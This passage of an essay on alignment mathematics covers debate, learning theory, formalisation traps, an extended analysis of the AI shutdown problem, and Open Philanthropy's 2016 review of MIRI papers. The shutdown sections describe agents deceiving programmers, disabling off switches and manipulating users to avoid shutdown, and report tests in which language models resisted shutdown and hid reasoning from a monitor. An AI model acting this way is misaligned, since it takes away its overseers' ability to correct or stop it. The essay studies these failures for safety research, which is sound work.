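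The theorem assumes debaters who can find any flaw and a judge who makes no mistakes. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how, without the first assumption, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many steps that neither side can find the wrong one. The critic may know that the argument fails somewhere but can't show the judge where. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in 2023 with protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent that can do exponentially more. These protocols apply to tasks that someone could in principle carry out as a long series of steps that a human can judge. Complexity theory provided the question, the standard of success and the tools for fixing the problem, but it can't be used to determine how closely a tired or biased human resembles the ideal judge.

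### Theories of what a network has learned

Alignment researchers can measure the learning coefficient $\lambda$ from singular learning theory. Levine explains that after $n$ examples, the expected error of an ideal Bayesian learner on new data is about $\lambda/n$. Researchers can also estimate the coefficient near the particular solution a network has reached. As small networks train, this estimate jumps at certain moments, which the researchers interpret as new internal structure forming. Related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model.

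Even if the theory turns out to describe ordinary training, it may not identify safe systems. Levine notes that a solution with a small coefficient could follow a shortcut that works only on the training data. The theory describes which solutions are geometrically simple, but a designer also needs to know whether the simple solution is the intended one.

Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and other physicists have developed since the late 1980s, describes what a perfect predictor has to remember. It groups all pasts that lead to the same predictions. For example, suppose a fair coin decides each symbol in a string of 0s and 1s, except that every 1 is followed by a 0. However long the string is, only its last symbol matters for predicting what comes next, so the predictor needs just two states.

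Language models are trained to predict, so this theory suggests what to look for inside them. In 2024 Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on data from processes whose hidden states they knew. They calculated how an ideal observer's beliefs about those states would change, and found the geometric pattern of those beliefs in the networks' internal activity. They could check this because they had designed the processes, but nobody has a comparable description of the process that generates human writing.

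### An invitation sorted by field

Levine's September 2026 survey applies the same approach to the whole subject. Levine writes that making AI legible, steerable and cooperative requires new mathematics, but arranges the material by existing field so that readers can turn straight to their own. The survey uses logic and game theory for cooperation between programs, probability for agents and their models of the world, algebra for the concepts that networks learn, and analysis and geometry for training. Levine intends its eight open problems for mathematicians with no experience of AI safety.

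The two statements fit together if "new mathematics" mostly means new theorems. Seven of the eight problems require a proof, a bound or a calculation about objects that the survey has already defined. One of these is to find how many experiments an observer needs to reconstruct an agent's model of the world from its choices. Only the remaining problem requires a new definition. It is to find a quantity to replace the learning coefficient at the points where networks that learn in stages pause, because the coefficient no longer makes sense there. Levine also places objects that alignment researchers invented within the old fields, listing logical induction under logic and game theory.

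At least one public funder recruits in a similar way. The UK AI Security Institute launched a fund called the Alignment Project in 2025. The fund's research agenda has separate headings for computational complexity theory, information theory and cryptography, economic theory and game theory, learning theory, and cognitive science. The agenda is only partly organised by discipline, since other headings, such as interpretability, are branches of AI research.

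Sorting problems by field makes it easy for specialists to start, but it also favours questions that suit their tools. Soares predicted that researchers in established fields would pass over questions that fit their methods badly, and Levine's list partly supports this. The survey treats "What is an agent?" as a central question and says that an answer would need precise definitions of goals and beliefs, but none of the eight problems is to find such a definition.

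### Waiting before formalising

In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, adamShimi (2021) advises researchers looking for such definitions to be patient. adamShimi, who has a doctorate in theoretical computer science, describes the appeal of mathematics from experience. Informal arguments fail when a colleague questions a term, whereas equations feel like real work.

The first trap is *obsessive formalisation*. A researcher rushes to define an idea, then studies the definition and forgets the idea. adamShimi admits doing this with goal-directedness, the property of pursuing a goal, until John Wentworth pointed out the problem.

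One can prove many correct theorems from a formal definition without learning anything about the concept it was meant to capture. For example, a natural first definition of goal-directedness, that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises some utility function, applies to every system. As Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, someone can construct a utility function for any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, so even a rock counts as a perfect agent. Kosoy thinks a more careful definition can succeed, though others have argued that behaviour alone can never reveal a utility function.

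The second trap is to judge a formalisation by the standards of pure mathematics. adamShimi thinks that complexity, elegance and generality matter less here than accuracy, and that graphs, basic probability and a little geometry are usually enough. Infra-Bayesianism, which uses measure theory and functional analysis, is a possible exception.

adamShimi suggests several precautions:

- List clear examples and counterexamples before writing a definition. A list that included a rock would have exposed the definition above.
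- Assume that a finished formalisation is wrong, and look for where it fails.
- Formalise the concept for one application at a time, then try to unify the results. Wentworth, commenting on the post, recommends at least three applications and compares this to fixing a point on a map by triangulation.
- Refuse to use mathematics for a while. This advice came from Garrabrant, who keeps his ideas vague until they settle into a final form.

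Garrabrant's habit suggests that waiting is compatible with very formal results, since his work produced both logical induction and factored sets. adamShimi also limits the advice to people with a mathematical background and encourages philosophers and social scientists to build more mathematical models.

People who work informally can believe they understand a concept when they do not. One of adamShimi's readers replied that writing a formalism tests understanding, much like trying to write a computer program that has the property in question. On this view, researchers should expect to produce many formalisms that look premature or useless, because those are failed tests. One example is the definition that makes a rock an agent. Someone who only talked about "pursuing a goal" might never have noticed that the phrase, taken literally, excludes nothing.

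adamShimi largely agreed, and accepted that anyone who fully understands a concept should be able to write it down as a mathematical model or a program. But some applications need only a partial understanding, and there a complete formalisation may not be worth the effort. Neither of them objects to writing a definition early, provided that the researcher is willing to throw it away.

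## Whether borrowed assumptions hide the hard part: the shutdown problem as a test

Hadfield-Menell suggests relaxing a model's unrealistic assumptions one at a time. This works well if the assumptions concern side issues, but advocates of new mathematics suspect that they often concern the main problem. When someone fits a problem into a known formalism, the definitions may assume away the difficulty, so nobody works on it.

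The shutdown problem is a fair test because people from both camps have worked on it since 2015, often from the same list of requirements. The task is to design an agent that neither prevents people from switching it off nor provokes them into doing so. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it is off.

### Shutdown in ordinary utility theory

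MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford posed the problem, and they used an established formalism to do so. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, assumed an agent that maximises expected utility, and looked for a utility function that would make it do five things:

1. shut down when someone presses the shutdown button
2. not prevent anyone from pressing it
3. not press it or cause anyone else to press it
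4. build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. An obvious design gives the agent one utility function, $U_N$, for normal work and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down once someone presses the button. Suppose, for illustration, that normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent expects 7. If it can deceive them into never pressing the button, and the deception reduces its utility by 1, it gets 9. If shutting down is worth 16 instead, the agent expects 13, but it can get 16 by behaving so badly that the programmers are sure to press the button.

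The agent has no reason to steer only if both cases are worth the same to it. Armstrong's technique of *utility indifference* keeps them equal by adding a compensation $f$ to the shutdown reward. It depends on the agent's first action $a_1$:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1]$$

The first term compensates the agent for the work it will miss, and the second cancels the reward it expects for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and will not give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

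The same theorem revealed two failures. The agent now values every first action at $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1]$, so it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If it writes the control software for heavy construction machinery, it will not spend even a second making the machinery obey shutdown commands, because it ignores the only case in which that would matter.

The other failure is that the agent may cause its own shutdown. Suppose normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If the button then stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. This would be hard to foresee from a description of indifference in words.

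Soares and colleagues suspected that the agent was confusing evidence with influence, and suggested replacing the conditional probabilities with some form of counterfactual reasoning. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed *causal indifference*, which does this using Pearl's notion of an intervention. The agent evaluates its plans twice, as if someone outside the model had set the button to "not pressed" and as if they had set it to "pressed". The coin then stays fair whatever the arm does, so the arm is worth nothing to the agent. Because the agent also prepares for the pressed case, it has a reason to build machinery that obeys. However, Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed.

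In 2015 Soares and colleagues thought a solution might require giving up utility maximisation altogether, but they did not know what could replace it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) keeps utility maximisation but makes the robot uncertain about the utility it should maximise, which, as in other assistance games, is the human's. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or press the off switch.

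Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 1.2$. A perfectly rational human allows the action only if it is good, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even though it thinks the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning underlies the classic theorem that free information never lowers expected utility.

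Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 12 = 6 - 10.8e$$

This is more than 1.2 only if $e$ is below about 0.44. At $e = 0.5$ the human's choice carries no information, so letting the human decide is no better than deciding at random.

The robot's willingness to defer also depends on how uncertain it is about the action's value. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth $10(1-e)$, so it gains nothing by deferring and loses if the human might make a mistake. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is certain and mistaken also has no reason to defer.

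Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to defer but was less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. They assumed that people are noisily rational, making more mistakes when less is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a MIRIx workshop, extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. It showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

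### When the machine's model is wrong

The robot in the game doesn't know what the human wants, but it has the right list of possibilities with the right probabilities. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that this kind of uncertainty would be enough to make a machine accept being switched off. They imagined a machine that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces that satisfaction. The machine would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

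Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turned this doubt into a numerical counterexample, with MIRI's support. A robot can take an action worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human or a safe alternative worth 1. Only the human knows $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$. A faulty robot thinks the action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human tells it about $\theta$ can change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the game is worth

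$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 50 = -1.05$$

An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot treats a shutdown order as information about $\theta$, and under its formula shutting down is not the best choice for either value of $\theta$. The off-switch game theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are correct.

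Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey. The human can now order the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else, which makes the game worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. But if the faulty robot finds a way to avoid the switch, it does so and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes robots without the fault shut down too, so the game is worth 0. A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off.

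Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. Carey replied that a robot could pass this test if it mistook two actions for the same one. If one of those actions was to shut down, the robot could ignore every order to shut down and still find its predictions accurate.

People need a shutdown button most when everything else has failed, so Carey objected to one that works only if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are all free of serious errors. Carey wanted a small module that engineers could verify separately and that the robot had no reason to remove. This meant rejecting an assumption of the theorem but keeping the formalism, since Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within CIRL.

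In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) found that the guarantee can fail even without a programming error. An assistant called Rob wants to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has one of 40.5, so Rob asks. But if the probability that Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants is above about 0.012, Rob does better by booking without asking. This threshold is far below 0.44 because Rob is already confident that the booking is good for Alice and the possible loss is small.

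Neth also questions whether machines will always value information. The theorem about free information requires an agent certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, but exact updating is computationally intractable. Agents that work with ranges of probabilities can also do better by staying ignorant, as with the player with the urn of red, black and yellow balls who abandons a good plan after hearing "not yellow".

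Neth concludes that proofs of this kind need strong assumptions to give interesting guarantees, but many real machines may not satisfy those assumptions. Weakening the assumptions would cover more machines, but little would follow from them.

### Learning first and deferring later

Yudkowsky's objection to the off-switch game concerns what happens as the machine learns. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a website he co-founded, explains it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine thinks one of two utility functions is correct and that each is equally likely. A compromise between them scores 30 under either. People know which is correct and would score 60 if the machine shut down and left things to them. If the machine must choose between the compromise and shutting down, it shuts down. But it can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function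 is correct, and then score 100.

The off-switch game gives the same result. Suppose the robot can disable its switch, learn the action's true value in some other way at a utility loss of $c$, and then decide. This is worth $6 - c$, which is more than deferring whenever $c$ is below $10.8e$. If the human errs 10% of the time and $c$ is 0.5, disabling the switch is worth 5.5 and deferring is worth 4.92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this limit in their conclusion, noting that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game.

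A defender of the game could reply that this does no harm if the correct utility function is among the machine's possibilities and the evidence leads it there, because the machine will end up doing what people want. But in that case people did not need the off switch to correct its goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI whose possibilities do not include the correct function. It wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It can learn the colour from people, but nothing it learns will make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

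Yudkowsky's objection therefore depends, like Carey's, on the machine's model being wrong. Yudkowsky adds that the machine's doubt, which was supposed to protect people from such errors, disappears as the machine learns. A capable machine can foresee this and resist shutdown from the start.

One option discussed on Arbital is to make the machine believe that it can learn nothing more from watching people. But then it would also learn nothing from their attempt to shut it down, so it would have no reason to defer. The entry calls for a "new meta-level idea", perhaps a machine that thinks its own way of resolving its doubts is flawed even after taking that flaw into account, but does not formally define one.

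### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt took a different approach and asked what would have to be true for people to be in control. They use a causal influence diagram in which the system makes a decision, the human then asks it to shut down or does not, and the system decides how to respond. Carey's thesis calls such diagrams *shutdown games*. Their example is a chatbot that earns reward for the time people spend talking to it. It can manipulate a user who is about to leave, and it can open a new chat window after the user has asked it to stop. They state three conditions:

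- **Obedience:** the system, along with any agents it has created, shuts down whenever the human asks.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks whenever, given what they can observe, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down.
- **Caution:** the human's expected utility if the system shuts down is at least 0, a neutral level.

The third condition is meant to stop a system from making itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would not dare to switch it off.

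Carey and Everitt prove that a system that meets all three conditions does not harm the human on average. If continuing looks worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks the system to stop, and an obedient system does. Otherwise continuing is at least as good. Writing $S=0$ for shutdown, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$$

Carey and Everitt call such a system *shutdown instructable*. They distinguish this from *shutdown alignment*, where the system shuts down when it should, whatever the human says. A chatbot could manipulate a user, work out what the user values, and then do the opposite of what the user asks. It might stop at all the right times, but it would not obey if the user's values changed and they simply wanted it to. Assistance games aim at shutdown alignment, which leads to a weak form of instructability only under further assumptions.

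This framework let Carey and Everitt compare earlier proposals. Both kinds of indifference work only if an indifferent system happens to leave the human vigilant. Their result for CIRL requires the system to know the human's values exactly by the time it responds. They also propose an algorithm that maximises any reward subject to the three conditions. It works by definition, but vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and a designer who could specify that utility would have little need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and present the conditions as a target for methods that do not need the true utility, such as debate between AI advisers or penalties for irreversible effects.

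### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from an ordinary Markov decision process and the 2015 requirements. The off-switch game needs a machine that already tries to maximise the human's utility. Hudson's method changes almost any goal into one that accepts correction. The machine first gets the ability to refuse shutdown requests at no cost. It then gets a new reward for each action:

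$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{I}(i = 1)$$

Here $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is what the action would earn under the original goal $G$ if the machine refused all requests, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting them ($i=1$). The machine considers only this immediate reward. With invented numbers, a robot on its way to a target might face these choices:

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
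|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the shutdown signal first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Disable the shutdown signal first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9 + δ |

The robot now goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown. Hudson claims the method meets every 2015 requirement except the one about building other agents, and offers an extension to cover it. In small simulated grids, standard training produced robots that resisted correction, and the transformation removed the resistance. Hudson also wrote a version into a language model's prompt, and the model then disguised its reasoning much less often to keep a monitor from shutting it down.

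Hudson notes that the method still does not discourage a machine from blocking requests if doing so does not lower its score, so engineers must make sure that it does. Carey's faulty robot, which earned a small reward by going round its switch, would still do so under Hudson's transformation, because that route scores higher under the original goal.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every problem of a class where the machine can tamper with its own reward or shut down, and where the reward wrongly counts some catastrophes as good. Nayebi therefore uses five separate utilities, which cover, in order of priority, deference, keeping the switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Their weights differ enough that success at the task can never outweigh deference.

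Nayebi proves that this machine always defers in a one-round off-switch game, however unreliable the human is. The design also avoids a paradox from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), in which giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. But the machine defers because the first utility gives it +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off. The hard part is now learning the five utilities accurately, which Nayebi regards as an ordinary machine learning problem. Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure in terms of the learning error, but this is reassuring only if the error is small, and Carey's sign error was not small.

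Other researchers keep finding flaws in assistance games and fixing them without abandoning the framework. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a robot that watches a human take an action that is the only good one for one goal and one of two good ones for another. If the robot starts with equal odds, seeing the action raises its confidence in the first goal to only 2/3, even if the human is perfectly rational. This can leave the robot too unsure of the true goal to accept correction properly. The paper proposes that the human choose actions that teach and that the robot interpret them that way, much as in the game with soup and sandwiches.

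These models mostly leave out how clearly people word the shutdown request, and experiments suggest that this matters. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When they were told to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. In the off-switch game the human presses the switch directly, so this kind of misunderstanding cannot arise. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, so researchers can now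 test for such misunderstandings more widely.

### Whether new mathematics has done better

No new formalism has solved the shutdown problem or come clearly closer than extensions of old ones have. Logical induction and factored space models deal with other questions. Infra-Bayesianism drops the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, which might make it seem more promising, but its regret bounds so far do not cover a machine deciding whether to accept correction. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still described building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

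The philosopher Elliott Thornley has come closest to the break with utility maximisation that Soares and colleagues had in mind. Expected utility theory assumes that an agent can compare any two outcomes. Thornley's agents have a preference between two futures only if both last equally long, so they have no reason to give anything up to run longer. His definition is new, but decision theorists had already studied incomplete preferences, and Thornley presented the shutdown problem to them in *Philosophical Studies*. His proposal therefore also extends an established theory, by dropping one of its axioms.

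Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds in 2026, and the agents scored close to the maximum on both neutrality about length and success at each length. Thorstad thinks such agents give up a lot. If pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, the agent still picks each length half the time, however many more coins it could collect in the longer game. Hudson adds that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain.

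Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, abandon indifference and propose a machine whose only final goal is to be shut down. Soares and colleagues worried that such a machine would manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that they can answer this worry. Their proposal changes the machine's goal and needs no new mathematics.

Thornley also proved a theorem that helps explain why the problem is hard. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably stop people from pressing it. Thorstad accepts the proof but questions the assumption that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad also adds a step in which a human first asks the agent to shut down. An agent that cares about people would treat the request as a warning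 of danger, and might then prefer to shut down. This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, and Neth's objections apply here too.

### How quickly the flaw came to light

The off-switch game's weakness did not stay hidden for long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues posted the game in November 2016 and named both model errors and other sources of information as open issues. Ten months later, Carey published the counterexample, which required changing only one sign in one term of the reward function. Thornley had listed all six assumptions of his theorem, so Thorstad could likewise go straight to the doubtful one.

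But Soares and colleagues had already described this weakness in words in January 2015, before the game, with their example of the machine that drugs people. Formal work came first for the other flaw, the mechanical arm, which they found by working through the consequences of a theorem. In both cases, an established formalism made the flaw exact enough for others to work on.

The critics are right on one point, that a borrowed assumption can hide the main difficulty. Assuming that the truth is among an agent's hypotheses usually does limited damage, because an engineer who notices poor results can step in and change the model. But the shutdown problem is about whether the engineer will be able to step in. The assumption was a convenience in its original field and became the main difficulty when alignment researchers borrowed it, and nothing in the formalism indicated the change.

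Finding the difficulty has also proved much easier than removing it. In Carey and Everitt's work, the difficulty lies in the human's true utility; in Nayebi's, in the accuracy of five learned scores; and in Hudson's, in what the agent gives up to bypass the switch. A reader can point to the exact line in each where it appears, which is an advantage over an argument in prose, but after more than a decade nobody has a design that avoids it.

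## Whether outsiders can judge work in a new formalism

Any researcher who knew Markov decision processes could check Carey's counterexample to assistance games. But when a formalism is new, its inventors may be the only people who understand both the definitions and the reasons for them, so a funder or prospective student has to decide how far to trust the inventors. Open Philanthropy faced this decision in 2016, when it considered a large grant to MIRI, and it left an unusually full public record.

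### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results, preferring work by newer staff because a large grant would pay for more hiring. MIRI sent five:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about software that reasons about its own proofs
- an unfinished draft by Kosoy on "optimal predictors"
- *Inductive Coherence*, which gives unproven mathematical claims probabilities that respect the logical relations between them
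- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, which learns such probabilities from observed frequencies
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four papers, with two advisers on each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It asked these reviewers how new, correct and difficult the results were and how much the results added to the understanding of reasoning. It left the advisers to judge whether the work would make AI safer. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

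MIRI thought logical induction was its most impressive result, but the outside academics never reviewed it because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation and wrote reviews.

Reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised might produce about as much in one to three years, and that a supervised student would produce substantially more. They generally did not think solving the agenda's problems was crucial for safety, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

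Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI \$1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers, but gave \$500,000 instead. It gave something partly because it doubted its own verdict, since few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic. He may have understood the work better than the others, but he had also collaborated with MIRI, and a funder can't easily tell which explains his optimism.

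### The dispute over delayed feedback

Open Philanthropy published *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* in 2016. The sharpest disagreement concerns *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016). They wanted to use the results of smaller computations to predict the results of computations too large to run. In their model, a forecaster makes a prediction in each round, and there is no limit on how long it may have to wait to learn the outcome.

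Learning theorists already had a standard way to combine the predictions of several experts, the exponentially weighted average. An expert $i$ whose past errors add up to a loss of $L_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i \propto e^{-\eta L_i}$$

where $\eta$ sets how quickly the forecaster abandons experts with bad records. One outside reviewer asked what was wrong with simply using this method.

Soares replied that it fails on an example in the paper. In a version with simple numbers, one toss of a fair coin fixes the right answer, 1 or 0, for every round in each batch, and the forecaster learns the answer only when the batch ends. The batches last 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, and so on. One expert always predicts 1, another always 0, and a third always 1/2. The loss in each round is the squared error. Nobody can predict the coin, so 1/2 is the best prediction.

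Suppose the answer in the third batch was 1. The expert who always predicts 1 then has a total loss of at most 11. The one who predicts 1/2 has a loss of 27.75, and the one who predicts 0 has at least 100. With $\eta = 1$, the standard forecaster gives nearly all the weight to the expert who predicts 1, and it predicts 1 for the next 1,000 rounds. It will lose either 0 or 1,000, an average of 500, while a constant prediction of 1/2 would lose 250. The same thing happens in the next batch, which is ten times longer. Soares adds that letting old losses fade does not help.

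Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm instead compares experts on a sparse selection of rounds, spaced so that the outcome of each is known before the next. In the coin example, it uses at most one round from each batch, so a long batch counts for no more than a short one. They proved that if one of the experts makes the best possible predictions, the algorithm's predictions eventually approach that expert's.

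The reviewer who asked about the standard method also found gaps in this proof. One step took a bound on the probability that a random total exceeds a fixed number and applied it to a number that was itself random. This is invalid because if the number were the total itself, the total would always reach it. The proof also assumed without argument that a certain sequence was a Markov chain and that one quantity revealed nothing about later observations. The reviewer suspected that "considerable effort" could repair these gaps. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications that dealt with the last two points. Here the reviewer was right, and did not need to share MIRI's interest in the problem to find the gaps.

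The reviewer also said that the existing framework for delayed feedback would have been "completely sufficient". A 2013 theorem by Joulani, György and Szepesvári, who helped develop that framework, allows unlimited delays as long as they grow more slowly than the time elapsed. The delays in the coin example don't meet this condition. The first outcome of the fourth batch arrives about 1,000 rounds late, when only 1,111 rounds have passed. Soares was therefore right that the differences from standard work mattered, and the reviewer agreed that both of the paper's main results were new.

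But the paper could have stated a new result in the old vocabulary, and specialists would then have recognised the coin example as a case just outside the conditions of a theorem they knew. Soares accepted that the notation was more unusual than necessary, explaining that "we aren't natives to this subfield". The paper still says that earlier work assumes bounded delays, although the reviewer had pointed out the mistake. The unfamiliar presentation made it harder to reach a field that is still active. For instance, *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) splits a learner's regret into one part due to learning and another due to delay.

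### When the specialists disagree

Another outside reviewer disputed the reason for abandoning regret, the usual measure of success. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had argued that even the best forecaster can have large regret when delays are unlimited. In the coin example, after a long batch of 1s, the expert who always predicted 1 looks far better in hindsight than the one who predicted 1/2. The reviewer replied that regret in a random environment normally compares expected losses, and that the best forecaster does well by that measure.

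This criticism of the argument is fair, but the standard method fails by the reviewer's measure too, because its expected loss in the fourth batch is 500, compared with 250.

The two outside reviewers also disagreed. One listed nine works on delayed feedback and corrected the paper's account of them, while the other knew of no earlier paper on unbounded delays. One thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor could replicate the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write up a correct proof, while the other thought any competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. Both were specialists, so reviewers from an established field also judge work imprecisely, at least when a paper lies at the edge of what they know.

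They agreed, however, that the result added little, and so did Soares. He valued the paper mainly because its method conflicted with that of *Inductive Coherence*. He had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he counted the two papers as a single result, but the reviewers assessed them separately. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* still noticed MIRI's difficulty in reconciling the two approaches, which later led to logical induction. The adviser called this difficulty "perhaps more interesting" than the paper and could imagine it leading somewhere. Someone outside MIRI could therefore identify the promising part, although this adviser found it in a MIRI blog post, not in the paper.

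### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Several reviewers objected that the theorems describe what happens after unlimited time. A system that satisfies *Inductive Coherence* may be certain of a claim it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computation. The same adviser noted that such a system could be dangerous when it has to act with limited computation.

An outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* noted that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time and suspected that no algorithm can compute how close its current answer is to the final one. If so, someone making a decision would not know whether to rely on the current answer. The reviewer who found the gaps in the other paper's proof thought it almost "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the original question arises from a shortage of it.

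Soares answered that the existing theories of ideal induction cannot be computed, so he considers a doubly exponential algorithm progress. He also argued that if a heuristic approximates something that would not work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. That is a good reason to discard methods that fail even with unlimited time, but it gives no assurance about methods that succeed only with unlimited time, which is what the reviewers were asking about. *Asymptotic Convergence* bounds how long its algorithm takes to converge, but its abstract calls the bounds "very weak".

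The adviser who pressed this objection hardest understood MIRI's purpose. The adviser accepted that faulty reasoning in a powerful AI could be extremely dangerous, and that simplified settings are a natural place to study it, but wanted to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably now. The theorems do not address that question.

### A prediction that cuts both ways

Before the reviews, Soares gave Open Philanthropy his odds on what the outside reviewers would think of each written paper.

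| Paper | Good | Indifferent | Bad | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |
| "Optimal predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Mostly unexcited |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Adds little; proofs need work |

MIRI also said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they did not have time for enough discussion. If that is true, bad reviews are only weak evidence against MIRI. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 90% of the time if the progress were real and 95% of the time if it were not. A funder who thought real progress was 50% likely would lower that estimate only to about 49% after an unimpressed review.

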